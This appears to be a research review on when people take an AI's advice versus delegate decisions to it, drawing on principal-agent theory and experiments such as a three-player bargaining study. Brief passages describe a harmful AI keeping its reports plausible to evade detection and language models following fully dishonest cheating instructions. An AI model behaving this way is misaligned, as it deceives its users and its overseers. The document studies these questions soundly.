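| The seller, giving advice a weight of 0.3 every time | 209 | 219 |
| The seller, adopting the advice whole 30% of the time | 323 | 357 |
| The agent alone | 144 | 256 |
| The seller, using the best possible weight | 106 | 156 |

The seller does better by delegating to the first agent than by discounting its advice. With the second agent, the seller does better by discounting the advice (219) than by delegating (256), although the agent is more accurate than the seller, because even a badly weighted second opinion cancels some of the error.

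The more people discount advice, the less accurate an agent has to be for delegating to it to produce a smaller error than taking its advice. At a weight of 0.39, the average in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the agent's expected squared error (A) has to be below 44% of the person's (J). At 0.5 it has to be below a third, the same threshold Bednarik and Schultze give for when someone who averages should switch to adopting the better estimate. At the best possible weight, delegating never produces a smaller error, because the error from taking advice is then AJ / (A + J), which is always less than A. Heavy discounting therefore strengthens the case for delegating, and teaching people to use advice better weakens it.

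Bednarik and Schultze also consider judges who are wrong about how accurate they are compared with the advisor. Suppose a person acts as if A / J were p times its true value. With the resulting weight, the condition above shows that delegating is better only if A / J is below 1 − 2/p. Anyone who overrates themselves by a factor of two or less therefore does better to hear the agent and then decide than to delegate. Giving the agent a weight of 0.3 when A = 144 implies overrating oneself by a factor of about 6.5.

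All of this assumes that the seller moves 30% of the way toward the advice every time. A seller who adopts the agent's price 30% of the time, regardless of who is right, and otherwise ignores it gives the advice the same average weight. But with the first agent, this seller's expected squared error is 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 144, or about 323. For this seller, delegating gives a lower expected squared error whenever the agent is more accurate than the seller.

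Real judges do some of each, so we can't tell from an average weight of 0.3 whether people would gain from handing the decision over to an agent like the second one.

How far people move toward advice doesn't show whether they would let an agent act for them. A seller might move only 30% of the way toward a suggested price and still let the agent sell everything in the garage to have the afternoon free.

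### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out the free afternoon, which can easily outweigh a difference in accuracy. Suppose each unit of squared error costs the seller one cent, so that a price 20 euros off costs 4 euros. Delegating to the second agent then costs 37 cents more than discounting its advice, and few people would research the price of a bicycle to save that much.

Assuming independent errors is likely to understate the seller's expected squared error, since a seller and an agent who look at the same misleading listings will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of r, the seller's expected squared error rises by 2w(1 − w)r√(JA). With the second agent, a correlation of 0.5 raises it from 219 to 286, which makes delegation, at 256, the better choice. Delegation is better at any correlation above about 0.28. The reanalysis by Berger and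 colleagues found that people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

Squared error also penalizes a price 20 euros too low the same as one 20 euros too high. A seller can lower a high price next week, but a bicycle priced too low may sell within the hour. Seeing an action before it happens is more valuable when the action is harder to undo.

Looking at an agent's advice is more valuable when the agent makes rare blunders. Suppose an agent is typically off by 10 euros, but one time in a hundred it misidentifies the bicycle's model and is off by 100. Its expected squared error is 199, about the same as for an agent that is always off by 14 euros. If the seller approves everything except the blunders and prices those bicycles personally, the expected squared error falls to 103. The steadier agent makes no blunders for the seller to catch. The formula gives nearly the same result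 for both agents because it assumes that the seller gives every piece of advice the same weight, even when it is absurd.

Questions in advice experiments are also independent of one another, whereas an agent's steps often aren't. An agent clearing out a garage has to identify each item, look up similar sales, set a price and answer buyers. If it gets each of twenty steps right 98% of the time, and any mistake spoils the job, it completes only 67% of jobs correctly. A person who caught half the mistakes as they happened would raise that to 82%. Someone who judged the agent by its 98% accuracy on a single step might greatly overestimate how often it completes a job correctly.

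### When the person and the agent have different goals

The calculation also assumes that the seller and the agent are aiming at the same price. Suppose a marketplace that earns more from expensive listings supplies the first agent, and the agent's prices are 10 euros too high on average. The expected squared error of delegation rises from 144 to 244. A seller who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 takes on only 3 euros of the bias, so the error rises only from 209 to 218, and delegation is now the less accurate choice.

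Economists who study this problem in companies call the person who starts with the right to decide the principal, and the person who does the work the agent. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model to explain why the right to decide (formal authority) often doesn't bring effective control (real authority).

In their model, both parties investigate a set of possible projects. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. The best project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favorite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α measures how well their interests match. A principal who keeps the right to decide picks the best project when informed, and otherwise approves whatever an informed agent proposes. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the principal expects to gain

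EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the principal gives the right away, an informed agent picks the agent's own favorite. What the principal knows then matters only when the agent knows nothing:

eαB + (1 − e)EB

The difference between the two is Ee(1 − α)B. This is what the principal gains by keeping the right to decide, assuming the principal and the agent each put in the same effort whoever holds that right. If the principal is never informed, the difference is zero, however much their interests conflict.

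Suppose B is 100, α is 0.8 and the agent is informed 90% of the time. The right to decide is worth 9 to a principal who is informed half the time, but only 0.9 to one who is informed 5% of the time. An approval step is likewise worth little to someone who rarely looks into the proposals.

Rubber-stamping is sensible in this model because an uninformed principal who changed the proposal would be guessing and could easily choose something worse. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the reasons principals end up in this position. Both seem likely for someone who gets a hundred approval requests a day from an AI agent.

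Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in giving formal authority away. The principal loses control, but the agent takes more initiative because it has more reason to investigate when nobody can overrule it. This probably does not apply to software. A company can instruct an AI agent to research prices whether or not anyone will review the result, and the AI agent has no obvious reason to be less careful when someone will.

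Their idea of contingent delegation, in which the agent starts without approval and the principal can stop the project later at a cost, fits AI agents better. The principal steps in only when the mistake costs more than the reversal. If canceling a sale costs the seller 30 euros in refunds and trouble, the seller will accept a price that is 20 euros too low. A record of few reversals therefore would not prove that the seller was happy with the prices.

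### Asking for a report or handing over

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that the seemingly cautious choice of keeping a decision and asking for a report can be worse than delegating the decision to a better-informed agent. The principal does better to delegate if their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty.

Suppose the right price for the bicycle is equally likely to be anything from 400 to 600 euros. The agent knows the right price but aims 20 euros higher, and the seller knows about this bias. If the seller delegates, every price is 20 euros too high, which gives a squared error of 400.

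If the seller asks for a report instead, the agent has a reason to exaggerate and the seller has a reason to mark the figure down, so the seller can't believe any exact figure. In Crawford and Sobel's standard model of such reports, the agent can credibly report only whether the right price is above or below 460. The seller then lists at 530 or 430, the middle of each range. If the right price is exactly 460, the agent would like 480, which is equally far from both list prices, so the agent gains nothing by lying about which side of 460 the right price is on. The seller's expected squared error is about 1,233, three times as large as under delegation.

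With a large enough bias, the result reverses. If the agent aimed 60 euros too high, delegation would give a squared error of 3,600. The seller would do better to ignore the agent and list the bicycle at 500, which would give an expected squared error of about 3,333.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that a principal can also delegate with restrictions. In the example with a 20-euro bias, forbidding any price above 580 would lower the expected squared error from 400 to about 347. They also list cases where Dessein's result can fail, such as when the principal has private information or doesn't know how far the agent's interests diverge. People in experiments also reveal more than the theory predicts, perhaps because some dislike lying.

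Whether the result applies to an AI agent depends on whether the agent slants its reports to influence the decision. If a pricing system gives the same figure whether or not a person will review it, the seller can subtract the known 20-euro bias and get exactly the right price. Asking for a report is then better than delegating, apart from the time it takes.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This finding comes from a setting where the decision can take many values, but many approval requests are yes-or-no questions, such as whether to send a payment. It is therefore a weaker argument against approval steps than it first appears.

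*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies yes-or-no decisions, such as those of a bank that relies on loan officers who earn more when loans go through. If the bank has no information of its own and the officer's bias is small, following the officer's recommendation gives the same result as letting the officer decide. The bank is better off keeping the decision if the bias is large enough to make the recommendation worthless, or if the bank has information of its own. Similarly, a seller who knows that a particular buyer never pays has a good reason to require their own approval for each sale.

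These models assume that the principal knows which way the agent leans. In *Friend or Foe (2025)*, the person using an AI can't tell whether it wants to help or harm them. The AI reports how likely various outcomes are, for example for heart patients who might have a procedure, and the person follows whichever rule is best given that report. A harmful AI has to keep its report plausible to avoid detection. The paper studies how to limit the possible damage by controlling what information and discretion the AI gets.

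People also rarely have to choose between delegating everything and delegating nothing. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that to be willing to delegate every possible decision, a person must totally trust the agent's beliefs if their values match, and any difference in values must be very small. The requirements can be much lower for a particular set of tasks, especially if the agent can take on problems the person would never get to. For example, someone selling the contents of a garage may do better with an agent that lists everything at 10 euros too much than with a perfectly faithful one that can only sell the bicycle.

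## What experiments on delegation have found

People usually give too little weight to the advice they receive, and they may be just as reluctant to hand over decisions. They may keep a decision because they believe they will decide better than anyone else, which is often overconfidence, or because they like deciding enough to accept a worse result.

The weight of advice measures how far people move toward a suggestion, but not why. A seller who moves only 30% of the way toward a suggested price has a weight of 0.3, whether they think the suggestion is poor or want the price to be their own. Economists who study delegation separate these reasons by measuring what people believe, or by using tasks where skill makes no difference.

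### What people pay to keep control

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had people choose between betting that they would answer one quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Based on those estimates, they should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of their choices, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

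According to a 2012 draft of the paper, participants looked at each logic question for 15 seconds, which was rarely long enough to solve it, and stated the chance of a correct answer. The payment rule rewarded them for stating what they believed. They then made ten bets with the two probabilities on the screen and the questions hidden. The prize was always $20, so even a very cautious person who cared only about money would pick the higher probability.

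People with accurate beliefs and no preference for control would have bet on themselves half the time. In the draft, the 86 people who saw their own probabilities bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices, while their beliefs justified doing so in 56.3%. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over 50%, and a preference for control explains about one third. Another 22 people saw the questions but never stated probabilities, and they bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices. If their beliefs resembled everyone else's, a preference for control explains 58% of their excess. Owens and colleagues suspect that people hesitate to pick the worse bet when they can see the probabilities, but someone deciding whether to use an AI agent seldom has such figures.

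Individual premiums vary around their average as much as individual weights of advice do. Of the 69 people in the draft who followed a consistent rule, 45 never knowingly gave up money to keep control or to avoid it, 18 paid to keep it, and 6 paid to get rid of it. Some of the 45 used control as a tie-breaker. Of the 26 who faced at least one choice where both bets looked equally good, 19 bet on themselves every time.

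Betting on a partner is only a limited form of delegation. It saved participants no work, since they had to take the quiz anyway, and the partner made no decisions for them. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, tested something closer to an agent that acts. They asked people to pick the better of two shapes, to win £10 on some trials and to avoid losing £10 on others. The winning shapes were random, so everyone was right about half the time.

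After 120 practice trials, participants could let a computer algorithm choose for them. Each trial had a new algorithm with a stated success rate and fee. The experimenters called these algorithms "artificial advisors", but the algorithms gave no advice. Participants saw the shapes and the algorithm's success rate, decided whether to delegate, and never learned the outcome of the trial. On a gain trial, for example, delegating to an algorithm that was right 80% of the time and charged no fee was worth £8 on average, compared with £5 for the participant's own guess.

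Delegating paid better on half the trials, but the 50 people in the analysis delegated on only about 29% of all trials. They failed to delegate on nearly half the trials where delegating paid better, and delegated on only 5% of the trials where it didn't. On gain trials, the algorithm had to be worth £8.15 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as to decide for themselves, which implies a control premium of £3.15.

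Overconfidence explained little of this premium. Participants estimated their own accuracy at 57% on average, and adjusting for each person's estimate lowered the premium only to £2.50. On loss trials, the adjustment lowered it from £4.18 to £3.53.

A premium of £2.50 on a £10 prize means an algorithm had to be right about 25 percentage points more often than participants thought they themselves were. The equivalent in the 2012 draft by Owens and colleagues is 3 to 6 points. The participants choosing shapes had to work out each algorithm's value after its fee, and some may have disliked paying for something they could do for free. Part of the larger premium could come from the difficulty of that calculation or the dislike of paying, rather than from a love of control.

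Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also conclude that people knew they were losing money, because on average they estimated correctly how often they had made the right choice about delegating. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a person can know that about a quarter of their choices were wrong without knowing which ones.

The premium was about the same for gains and losses, so the wish to avoid blaming themselves for a loss was not why people delegated. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) found that having a choice made people more satisfied with gains but not with losses. People may therefore pay for control over a loss without being any happier for it.

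### Control when skill doesn't matter

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a task that removed overconfidence. One participant, the principal, held the right to choose between two projects and set the project's chance of success, with a higher chance costing more. The principal could give this right to another participant, the agent, who preferred a different project. Neither could be better at the task, because whoever held the right just picked the chance of success.

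In the experiment described in the 2013 working paper, the principal named the lowest chance of success the agent would have to choose for the principal to delegate the decision. At that chance of success, the principal should be indifferent between the gamble that follows from keeping the decision and the one that follows from delegating it. Later the principal put a cash value on each gamble, with no mention of projects or agents.

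If principals placed no value on control itself, they would have valued the two gambles equally. On average, they valued the delegation gamble 16.7% more. In effect, a principal who would get a gamble worth 100 by keeping the decision wanted one worth about 117 before giving the decision up. Since each principal priced both gambles, their attitude to risk affects both prices, and their guesses about what the agent would do don't matter.

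People valued control more when the stakes were higher, which makes this preference harder to dismiss as a habit they indulge when little money is involved. They also valued it more when the principal's and agent's interests were closer together, which is when the right to decide is worth least in Aghion and Tirole's model. Users might therefore resist delegating to an AI agent even after seeing proof that its goals match theirs.

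The agents in Bartling's experiment were people, and a principal might resent another person's power but not a computer program's. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), a follow-up in France and Japan, tested three possible motives for wanting to keep a decision: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance was significant in either country. People who want a result to depend on themselves give that up when they delegate to either a person or software, so this motive should also apply when the agent is an AI. The shape experiment, in which people paid to keep decisions from an algorithm, is consistent with this.

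### Are the reasons the same as for discounting advice?

People in these experiments delegate too little, partly because they are overconfident, which also seems to be one reason people underuse advice. But people give up much less control by taking advice than by delegating. Someone who fully adopts an advisor's estimate still makes the final decision and could have chosen differently, so wanting the final say gives them no reason to stay at 400 euros when an advisor suggests 500.

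A taste for self-reliance could explain why people in Soll and Mannes's experiment favored whichever number was labeled "own". No experiment described here measures beliefs, the taste for control and the weight of advice in the same people, so how much they overlap is unknown.

The two kinds of reluctance also need different remedies. Showing people that an advisor is better than they are should correct their overconfidence and lead them to give its advice more weight. It would not persuade someone who already believes the agent is better but still wants to decide. That person isn't necessarily making a mistake, since a seller who enjoys haggling over a bicycle may willingly accept less money in order to do it themselves.

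### Choosing between a person's forecasts and a model's

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion are also about delegation, although people often cite them as findings about advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as the success of business students. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or to a human's, in some cases their own.

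People who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who has made the same mistake.

Participants made this choice before seeing the forecasts their pay would depend on. They could not average the model's forecast with their own or throw out one that looked absurd. Logg and colleagues offered people a similar choice, and two thirds picked the algorithm over themselves, but these people had not seen it make any mistakes.

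A taste for control may have lowered the number of people who chose the model over their own forecasts, but it can't explain why seeing the model perform affected that choice. People who chose the model gave up the same control whether or not they had seen its mistakes. The control-premium experiments didn't test the effect of seeing errors, since participants chose without learning how earlier choices had turned out. People could therefore be reluctant to delegate to an AI agent both because they want to keep control and because they have seen it make mistakes.

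In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (posted in 2016 and published in 2018), Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust the model's forecasts if they chose to use it. These participants were considerably more likely to choose the model, even when they could adjust its forecasts only slightly. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference.

Making a limited adjustment differs greatly from ordinary advice taking. Suppose an agent wants to list the bicycle at 500 euros and the seller, who had 400 in mind, may change the price by at most 10. The lowest price the seller can choose is 490, which gives the agent's price a weight of at least 0.9. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people who could choose any answer gave advice an average weight of 0.39. Letting people make small changes can apparently get them to accept far more of a machine's judgment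 than they would take as advice.

*Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on preferences for authorship, explains both this and the control premium by people's desire to have a hand in the result. A small adjustment worked about as well as a large one, so it seems people mainly wanted some influence and did not need much. But making even a small adjustment also lets people see the forecast, and some may have valued that.

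These results are out of date for current AI. The "algorithm" was a forecasting model built for one task, and people could not instruct it in ordinary language. The aversion may have depended on the comparison being new to people, and in later experiments they were much more willing to let a machine decide.

### Support versus authority

Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments on how people deal with machines and tried to reconcile algorithm aversion with algorithm appreciation. They noticed that aversion appeared mostly when people chose whether a human or a machine would make a decision. When the machine only supported a human decision-maker, people often welcomed it and sometimes relied on it too much. They therefore proposed that people accept algorithmic support but resist giving up their authority entirely.

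In one set of medical experiments in the review, people resisted an AI that replaced the doctor, even when they knew it performed better, but did not resist one that supported the doctor. In another, people deciding who should make a moral decision in medicine most often chose a doctor advised by a computer over a doctor or a computer alone.

In such experiments, participants consider who should treat a patient or judge a moral question, but they don't give up a decision of their own. A patient loses no authority when a computer replaces the doctor, because the patient never had it. These results may show that people want some human in charge, which is different from wanting to be in charge themselves. Someone who has an AI agent clear out their garage is in the doctor's position, because they hand over decisions that were theirs to make.

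Dietvorst's and Logg's experiments also differ in other ways, as Chugunova and Sele acknowledge. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they often compared it with themselves rather than with another person. Either difference could produce aversion even if participants had no concern about authority. Chugunova and Sele call their idea a hypothesis that rests on relatively few studies, and they tested it directly in 2024.

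People who insist on keeping authority don't always use it. The same review describes experiments in which people had the final say but still let a machine's errors through. Pilots acted on a faulty automated warning or missed a problem the system had not flagged, and specialists reading mammograms missed cancers more often when a detection program had failed to mark them. Experience with automated systems did not seem to help, but stressing that people were accountable for the result did reduce errors.

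Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020) make a similar distinction in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, a review of 84 experiments from 29 publications. They separate advisory algorithms, which make recommendations, from performative ones, which carry out a task themselves. They call this difference algorithm agency and list it among the things that influence aversion to algorithms, along with how well the algorithm performs and how expert the human alternative is.

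Their distinction describes what the algorithm does, not what the person has seen or can still change. A program that prepares a listing and waits for approval does most of the task, but the person still decides whether to use the result. Jussupow and colleagues also count three kinds of behavior as aversion: choosing a human over an algorithm, using human support more often, and rating a human's actions more favorably. Only some choices between a human and an algorithm involve delegation. A review that pools all three behaviors can show that agency affects how people respond, but not how much authority they would hand over.

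### Evidence that people delegate willingly

Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, found that participants delegated decisions more often to an AI than to a person, especially when a decision could lead to losses. Candrian and Scherer attribute this to social risk, the risk of being betrayed or disappointed by the person one delegates to, which is much lower with a machine.

An experiment in Chugunova and Sele's review supports this explanation. People who had delegated a task were less angry about a bad result, and less pleased with a good one, when an algorithm had done the work than when a person had. That would make an algorithm relatively attractive to people who are mainly worried about a loss.

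People can prefer an AI agent to a human one and still show a control premium. A seller might rather have software sell a bicycle than have a neighbor do it, but still prefer to sell it personally. Comparing the two agents shows only which one people prefer, so testing whether they under-delegate requires comparing delegation with doing the task oneself.

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) directly varied how much authority participants would hand over. Participants compared a human expert and an algorithm side by side and marked on a seven-point scale which they preferred to invest money for them. Each either recommended an investment and waited for approval, or invested automatically with no way for participants to intervene. The promised return from each was either 3% or 21%.

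In a second experiment, participants had £1 to invest. If the agent they chose left them in control, they could press a button to buy or abort. The third used an imaginary dating service, where the expert or algorithm picked a partner with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. Each experiment had 210 or 211 participants, although the abstract gives a total of 841. The table gives the combined share of the variation in preferences that came from the benefits and the control the two agents offered.

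| Experiment | Variation explained by benefits | Variation explained by control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary investment | 46% | 3% |
| Investment of £1 | 46% | Less than 1% |
| Imaginary date | 18% | 28% |

With investments, people mostly chose the option likely to earn them more. Having control had a small effect on their choices when the investment was imaginary, and no statistically significant effect when they invested a real pound. With dating, they cared more about having the final say than about accuracy. They also slightly preferred the human matchmaker to the algorithm, whereas people showed no significant preference for a human or an algorithm in either investment experiment.

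The size of these effects depends on the values that Schaap and colleagues chose. A return of 21% is far better than one of 3%, and control might have mattered much more if the alternatives had been 9% and 10%. Owens and colleagues found this pattern with their quiz bets. People rarely bet against their own estimates when one bet was much better, but when the two probabilities were within 10 percentage points, they bet on themselves in 65.8% of choices, although their estimates justified doing so in only 53.8%. The real investment in Schaap and colleagues' study was also only a pound, and people may not care who controls so little money.

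Participants could not choose to do the investing or matchmaking themselves, so the experiments don't show how many would have done so. They do show that people would give up very little for an approval step on a profitable investment, but a lot for one on a date. The difference would make sense if people think anyone can judge a return but only they can judge a good match. Someone might then let an agent buy the cheapest train ticket without asking, but still want to approve the hotel.

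### Knowing which decisions to hand over

People who don't want control and aren't generally overconfident can still delegate badly by handing over the wrong cases. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, had people and an AI classify images. The AI did better alone than the people did. The combined results beat the AI working alone when the AI could pass images to people, but not when people decided which images to pass to the AI.

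Fügener and colleagues found that this happened because people could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong, which the researchers call a lack of metaknowledge. Aversion did not explain it, since people tried to follow a sensible strategy and appeared to value the AI's help.

A made-up example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose a person classifies 70 of 100 images correctly and an AI 80, and their mistakes are independent. Someone who knew exactly which 30 images they would get wrong could delegate those, and the AI would get 24 of them right, for a total of 94 correct. Someone with no idea, who delegated 30 images at random, would average 73 correct, fewer than the 80 they would get by delegating all 100.

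Berger and colleagues' discrimination score, a close counterpart from advice research, measures how well people tell an AI's good advice from its bad. But people taking advice see the AI's answer, and disagreement can prompt them to recheck their own, whereas people who delegate have to decide without that warning. Poor self-knowledge could therefore do more harm when an AI acts than when it advises, although it does no harm to someone who delegates everything.

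Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 participants play farmers who predicted how much extra water two invented crops would need. Participants received a simple rule that made one crop fairly easy, and had to work out the other from experience. For each crop, they could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, which was the same for both crops.

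The AI's accuracy on one crop gave no information about its accuracy on the other, but participants didn't judge the two separately. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, they delegated less of the easy one, although its predictions for the easy crop were the best possible. Errors on the easy crop could instead increase delegation of the hard one, possibly because participants who noticed them saw the AI as a specialist in the hard crop, but the pattern alone doesn't establish this.

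Most advice experiments use a single type of question, so they cannot detect effects like these, which matter more for an agent that does many jobs. A seller who sees an agent misidentify a lamp may stop it from selling the bicycle, even if it prices bicycles extremely well. This may be partly reasonable with a general-purpose agent, because its mistakes on one job can be evidence of how well it will do another. Erlei and colleagues ruled out such a link between jobs in their experiment, but a seller usually can't.

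The image and farming experiments also used narrow AI systems, which limits how far their numbers apply to current agents. People would still have trouble knowing their own weak spots when working with a more capable agent, but this would matter less, because the better an agent is at everything, the less people gain from choosing carefully what to delegate.

### What people ask an agent to do

People who delegate usually have to tell the agent what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied how the form of these instructions affects cheating. In their main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

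Other participants had a machine report their rolls for them. Some set a rule for each number, such as reporting a six after rolling a one, and about three quarters of them stayed honest. Others chose the examples that the machine would learn from, or set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Cheating was much more common with these methods, and fewer than one in five people who set a goal stayed honest. Setting a goal let people ask for profit without telling the machine to lie.

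The result was similar whether people had to delegate or could choose to, so it doesn't depend on dishonest people being more likely to use the machine.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for large language models and for human agents. People did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, the models followed them far more often than the human agents did. Explicit warnings against cheating in this particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

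In standard advice experiments, the judge does not control what the advisor says and gives no instructions, so the judge cannot set a vague goal as someone delegating to an agent can. Even someone who is advised to cheat has to enter the false number personally. In the closest parallel, Harvey and Fischer suggest that people take more advice on important judgments to share responsibility. But those people still make the decision themselves, while someone who sets a goal for an agent can avoid deciding on the dishonest act.

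This gives people a reason to delegate that works against the control premium. People may keep a decision when they want credit for the result but hand it over when they would rather not know how the result came about. For example, a seller who would never write that a scratched bicycle is in perfect condition might tell an agent to get as much for it as possible, then not read the listing the agent writes.

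## Experiments that compare the same AI advising and acting

Most experiments study either advice or delegation. They use different people, tasks and machines, and any of those differences could explain why their results disagree. A better test keeps the AI the same and changes only whether it advises or acts. Few researchers have tried this, and those who did left other factors uncontrolled.

### One model in three roles

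In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colors, so a trade could leave both sides better off. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. The game ended after nine turns. Players earned a bonus equal to their average gain per game.

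Every group played three games in random order. In each game the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, offered help in a different role.

| Role | What the AI does | What is left for the player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | Recommends an offer or a reply, with a reason | Submitting it, changing it or ignoring it |
| Coach | Comments on the player's own draft | Revising the draft or keeping it |
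| Delegate | Makes the offer or reply itself and explains it | Reading the explanation |

Players could also act without the AI on any turn, and their opponents couldn't tell whether they had used it. Using the Delegate was therefore a delegation choice for a single turn. Submitting the Advisor's offer was an adoption choice.

After the games, players said which kind of help they would want if they played again. The Advisor got 44% of the votes, the Delegate 19%, the Coach 15% and no AI 21%. People who chose the Advisor often said it was useful, and many liked keeping control. Those who chose the Delegate liked having less to think about.

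Players' choices were much less lopsided than their survey answers. They used the Advisor for 54.9% of their offers and the Delegate for 48.5%. When replying to other players' offers, they used each about a quarter of the time. The survey question allowed only one answer, so someone who liked the Advisor slightly better counted the same as someone who would never delegate. Asking people for their favorite can make them look far less willing to delegate than they are.

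Zhu and colleagues measured each group's total gain as a share of the most it could have earned from perfect trades. They compared these shares with those of 72 groups that had played without AI in an earlier experiment and averaged 0.537.

| Help available | Change in the group's share | p | p after correcting for three comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | +0.006 | .888 | 1.00 |
| Coach | +0.026 | .506 | 1.00 |
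| Delegate | +0.084 | .033 | .10 |

Only access to the Delegate seemed to help, and that result is no longer statistically significant after the correction. The tests also compare each role with people recruited earlier, although the random order would have allowed a more reliable comparison between the roles. One regression does compare the Advisor with the Delegate, adjusting for how often each player and their opponents used the AI, and it shows no significant difference in individual gains (p = .277).

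Delegating may help the group without helping the person who delegates. Access to the Delegate raised individual shares by 0.028 (p = .067, or .20 after correction). Zhu and colleagues divide this by 64.6%, the percentage of players who used the Delegate for at least one offer, to get 0.043. That calculation assigns the whole gain to players who delegated. But in the same games, those players earned an average share of 0.201, compared with 0.218 for players who never delegated an offer. The 0.043 is therefore weak evidence of what someone gains by delegating.

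### Did people filter out the AI's good offers?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter" in the Advisor and Coach games. The same model wrote the offers in every game, but in those two games people could bypass it, weaken its offers or ignore its comments. The Delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged. If this explanation is right, people lose the benefit of a good AI by interfering with it, much as judges in advice experiments lose accuracy by discounting good advice.

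Some of the evidence fits. The AI proposed trades of about 12 or 13 chips, compared with about 10 for people, who tended to favor small, even swaps. In every game, the accepted offers made with the AI's help created more value.

Bypassing the AI can't explain the difference between the roles, though, because players bypassed the Delegate slightly more often than the Advisor. Of the players who asked the Advisor for an offer, 70.6% submitted it unchanged. When players changed an offer, they made it smaller 49.1% of the time and larger 37.1% of the time, with an average cut of about half a chip. Roughly 39% of all offers in the Advisor games were therefore the AI's own, unaltered, which is modestly lower than the 48.5% in the Delegate games.

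The value of the accepted trades is a bigger problem for the explanation.

| Game | Average value created by an offer made with AI | Average value created by an offer made without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | $3.20 | $2.68 |
| Coach | $2.90 | $2.75 |
| Delegate | $3.29 | $3.11 |

Most of the Delegate's advantage per trade came from offers that people made without any AI. Those offers were worth 43 cents more in the Delegate games than in the Advisor games, while the Delegate's own offers were worth only 9 cents more than the AI-assisted offers in the Advisor games. If players had spoiled the Advisor's offers by editing them, that 9-cent gap should have been much larger. Closing it would have raised the value of the average trade in the Advisor games by about 4 cents, compared with about 22 cents for closing the gap in unassisted offers.

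Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bold offers improved the market for everyone. But the Advisor games had almost as many accepted AI-assisted offers (158, compared with 160 in the Delegate games), and these were almost as valuable, so they should have improved the market too. The researchers acknowledge this and suspect that self-selection explains at least part of the pattern. Strong bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves when the only alternative was to hand the turn to the Delegate. People may also have delegated when they saw no good trade and made their own offer when they saw one, which would make the unassisted offers look better.

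Players also completed more trades in the Delegate games (352) than in the Advisor games (324), which accounts for about half of the difference in total value between the two. Players who used the Advisor accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, compared with 49.8% for those who didn't. Zhu and colleagues think the AI's reasoning may have made people choosier. In that case, some trades fell through because people listened to the AI rather than filtering out its advice.

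Time pressure also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took an average of 10.55 seconds to respond. The Delegate then acted at once, while someone using the Advisor still had to read its suggestion with more than a sixth of the turn gone. Zhu and colleagues believe the delay discouraged people from using the Advisor and the Coach. But people used the Advisor more than the Delegate, so the delay can't have discouraged them from using it very much. It may have had more effect on what they did with the Advisor's offers, because someone with little time left is likely to submit an offer without checking it. Without a time limit, fewer than 70.6% might have left the offer unchanged. Stopping the clock while the AI was working would have removed the problem.

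A simulation by the same researchers also fits the filter explanation badly. Groups of only AI agents reached 0.595, 0.058 better than the human groups. Groups of people with access to the Delegate reached about 0.621, although people still made half of the offers and three quarters of the replies. If human interference held groups back, removing the humans altogether should have helped more than removing them some of the time. These figures are uncertain enough that the true order could be the reverse, but they don't support the explanation.

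So the experiment is better evidence about people's willingness to delegate than about how much they lose by editing advice. People handed over single turns nearly as readily as they asked for a recommendation, but they might be more reluctant to hand over a whole game, which the experiment didn't let them do. The model also had only a small lead over people in the simulation, and each needless edit would lose them more if that lead were larger. On the other hand, the players were anonymous strangers who parted after a few turns, so the even swaps that people liked couldn't earn them goodwill that would help them later.

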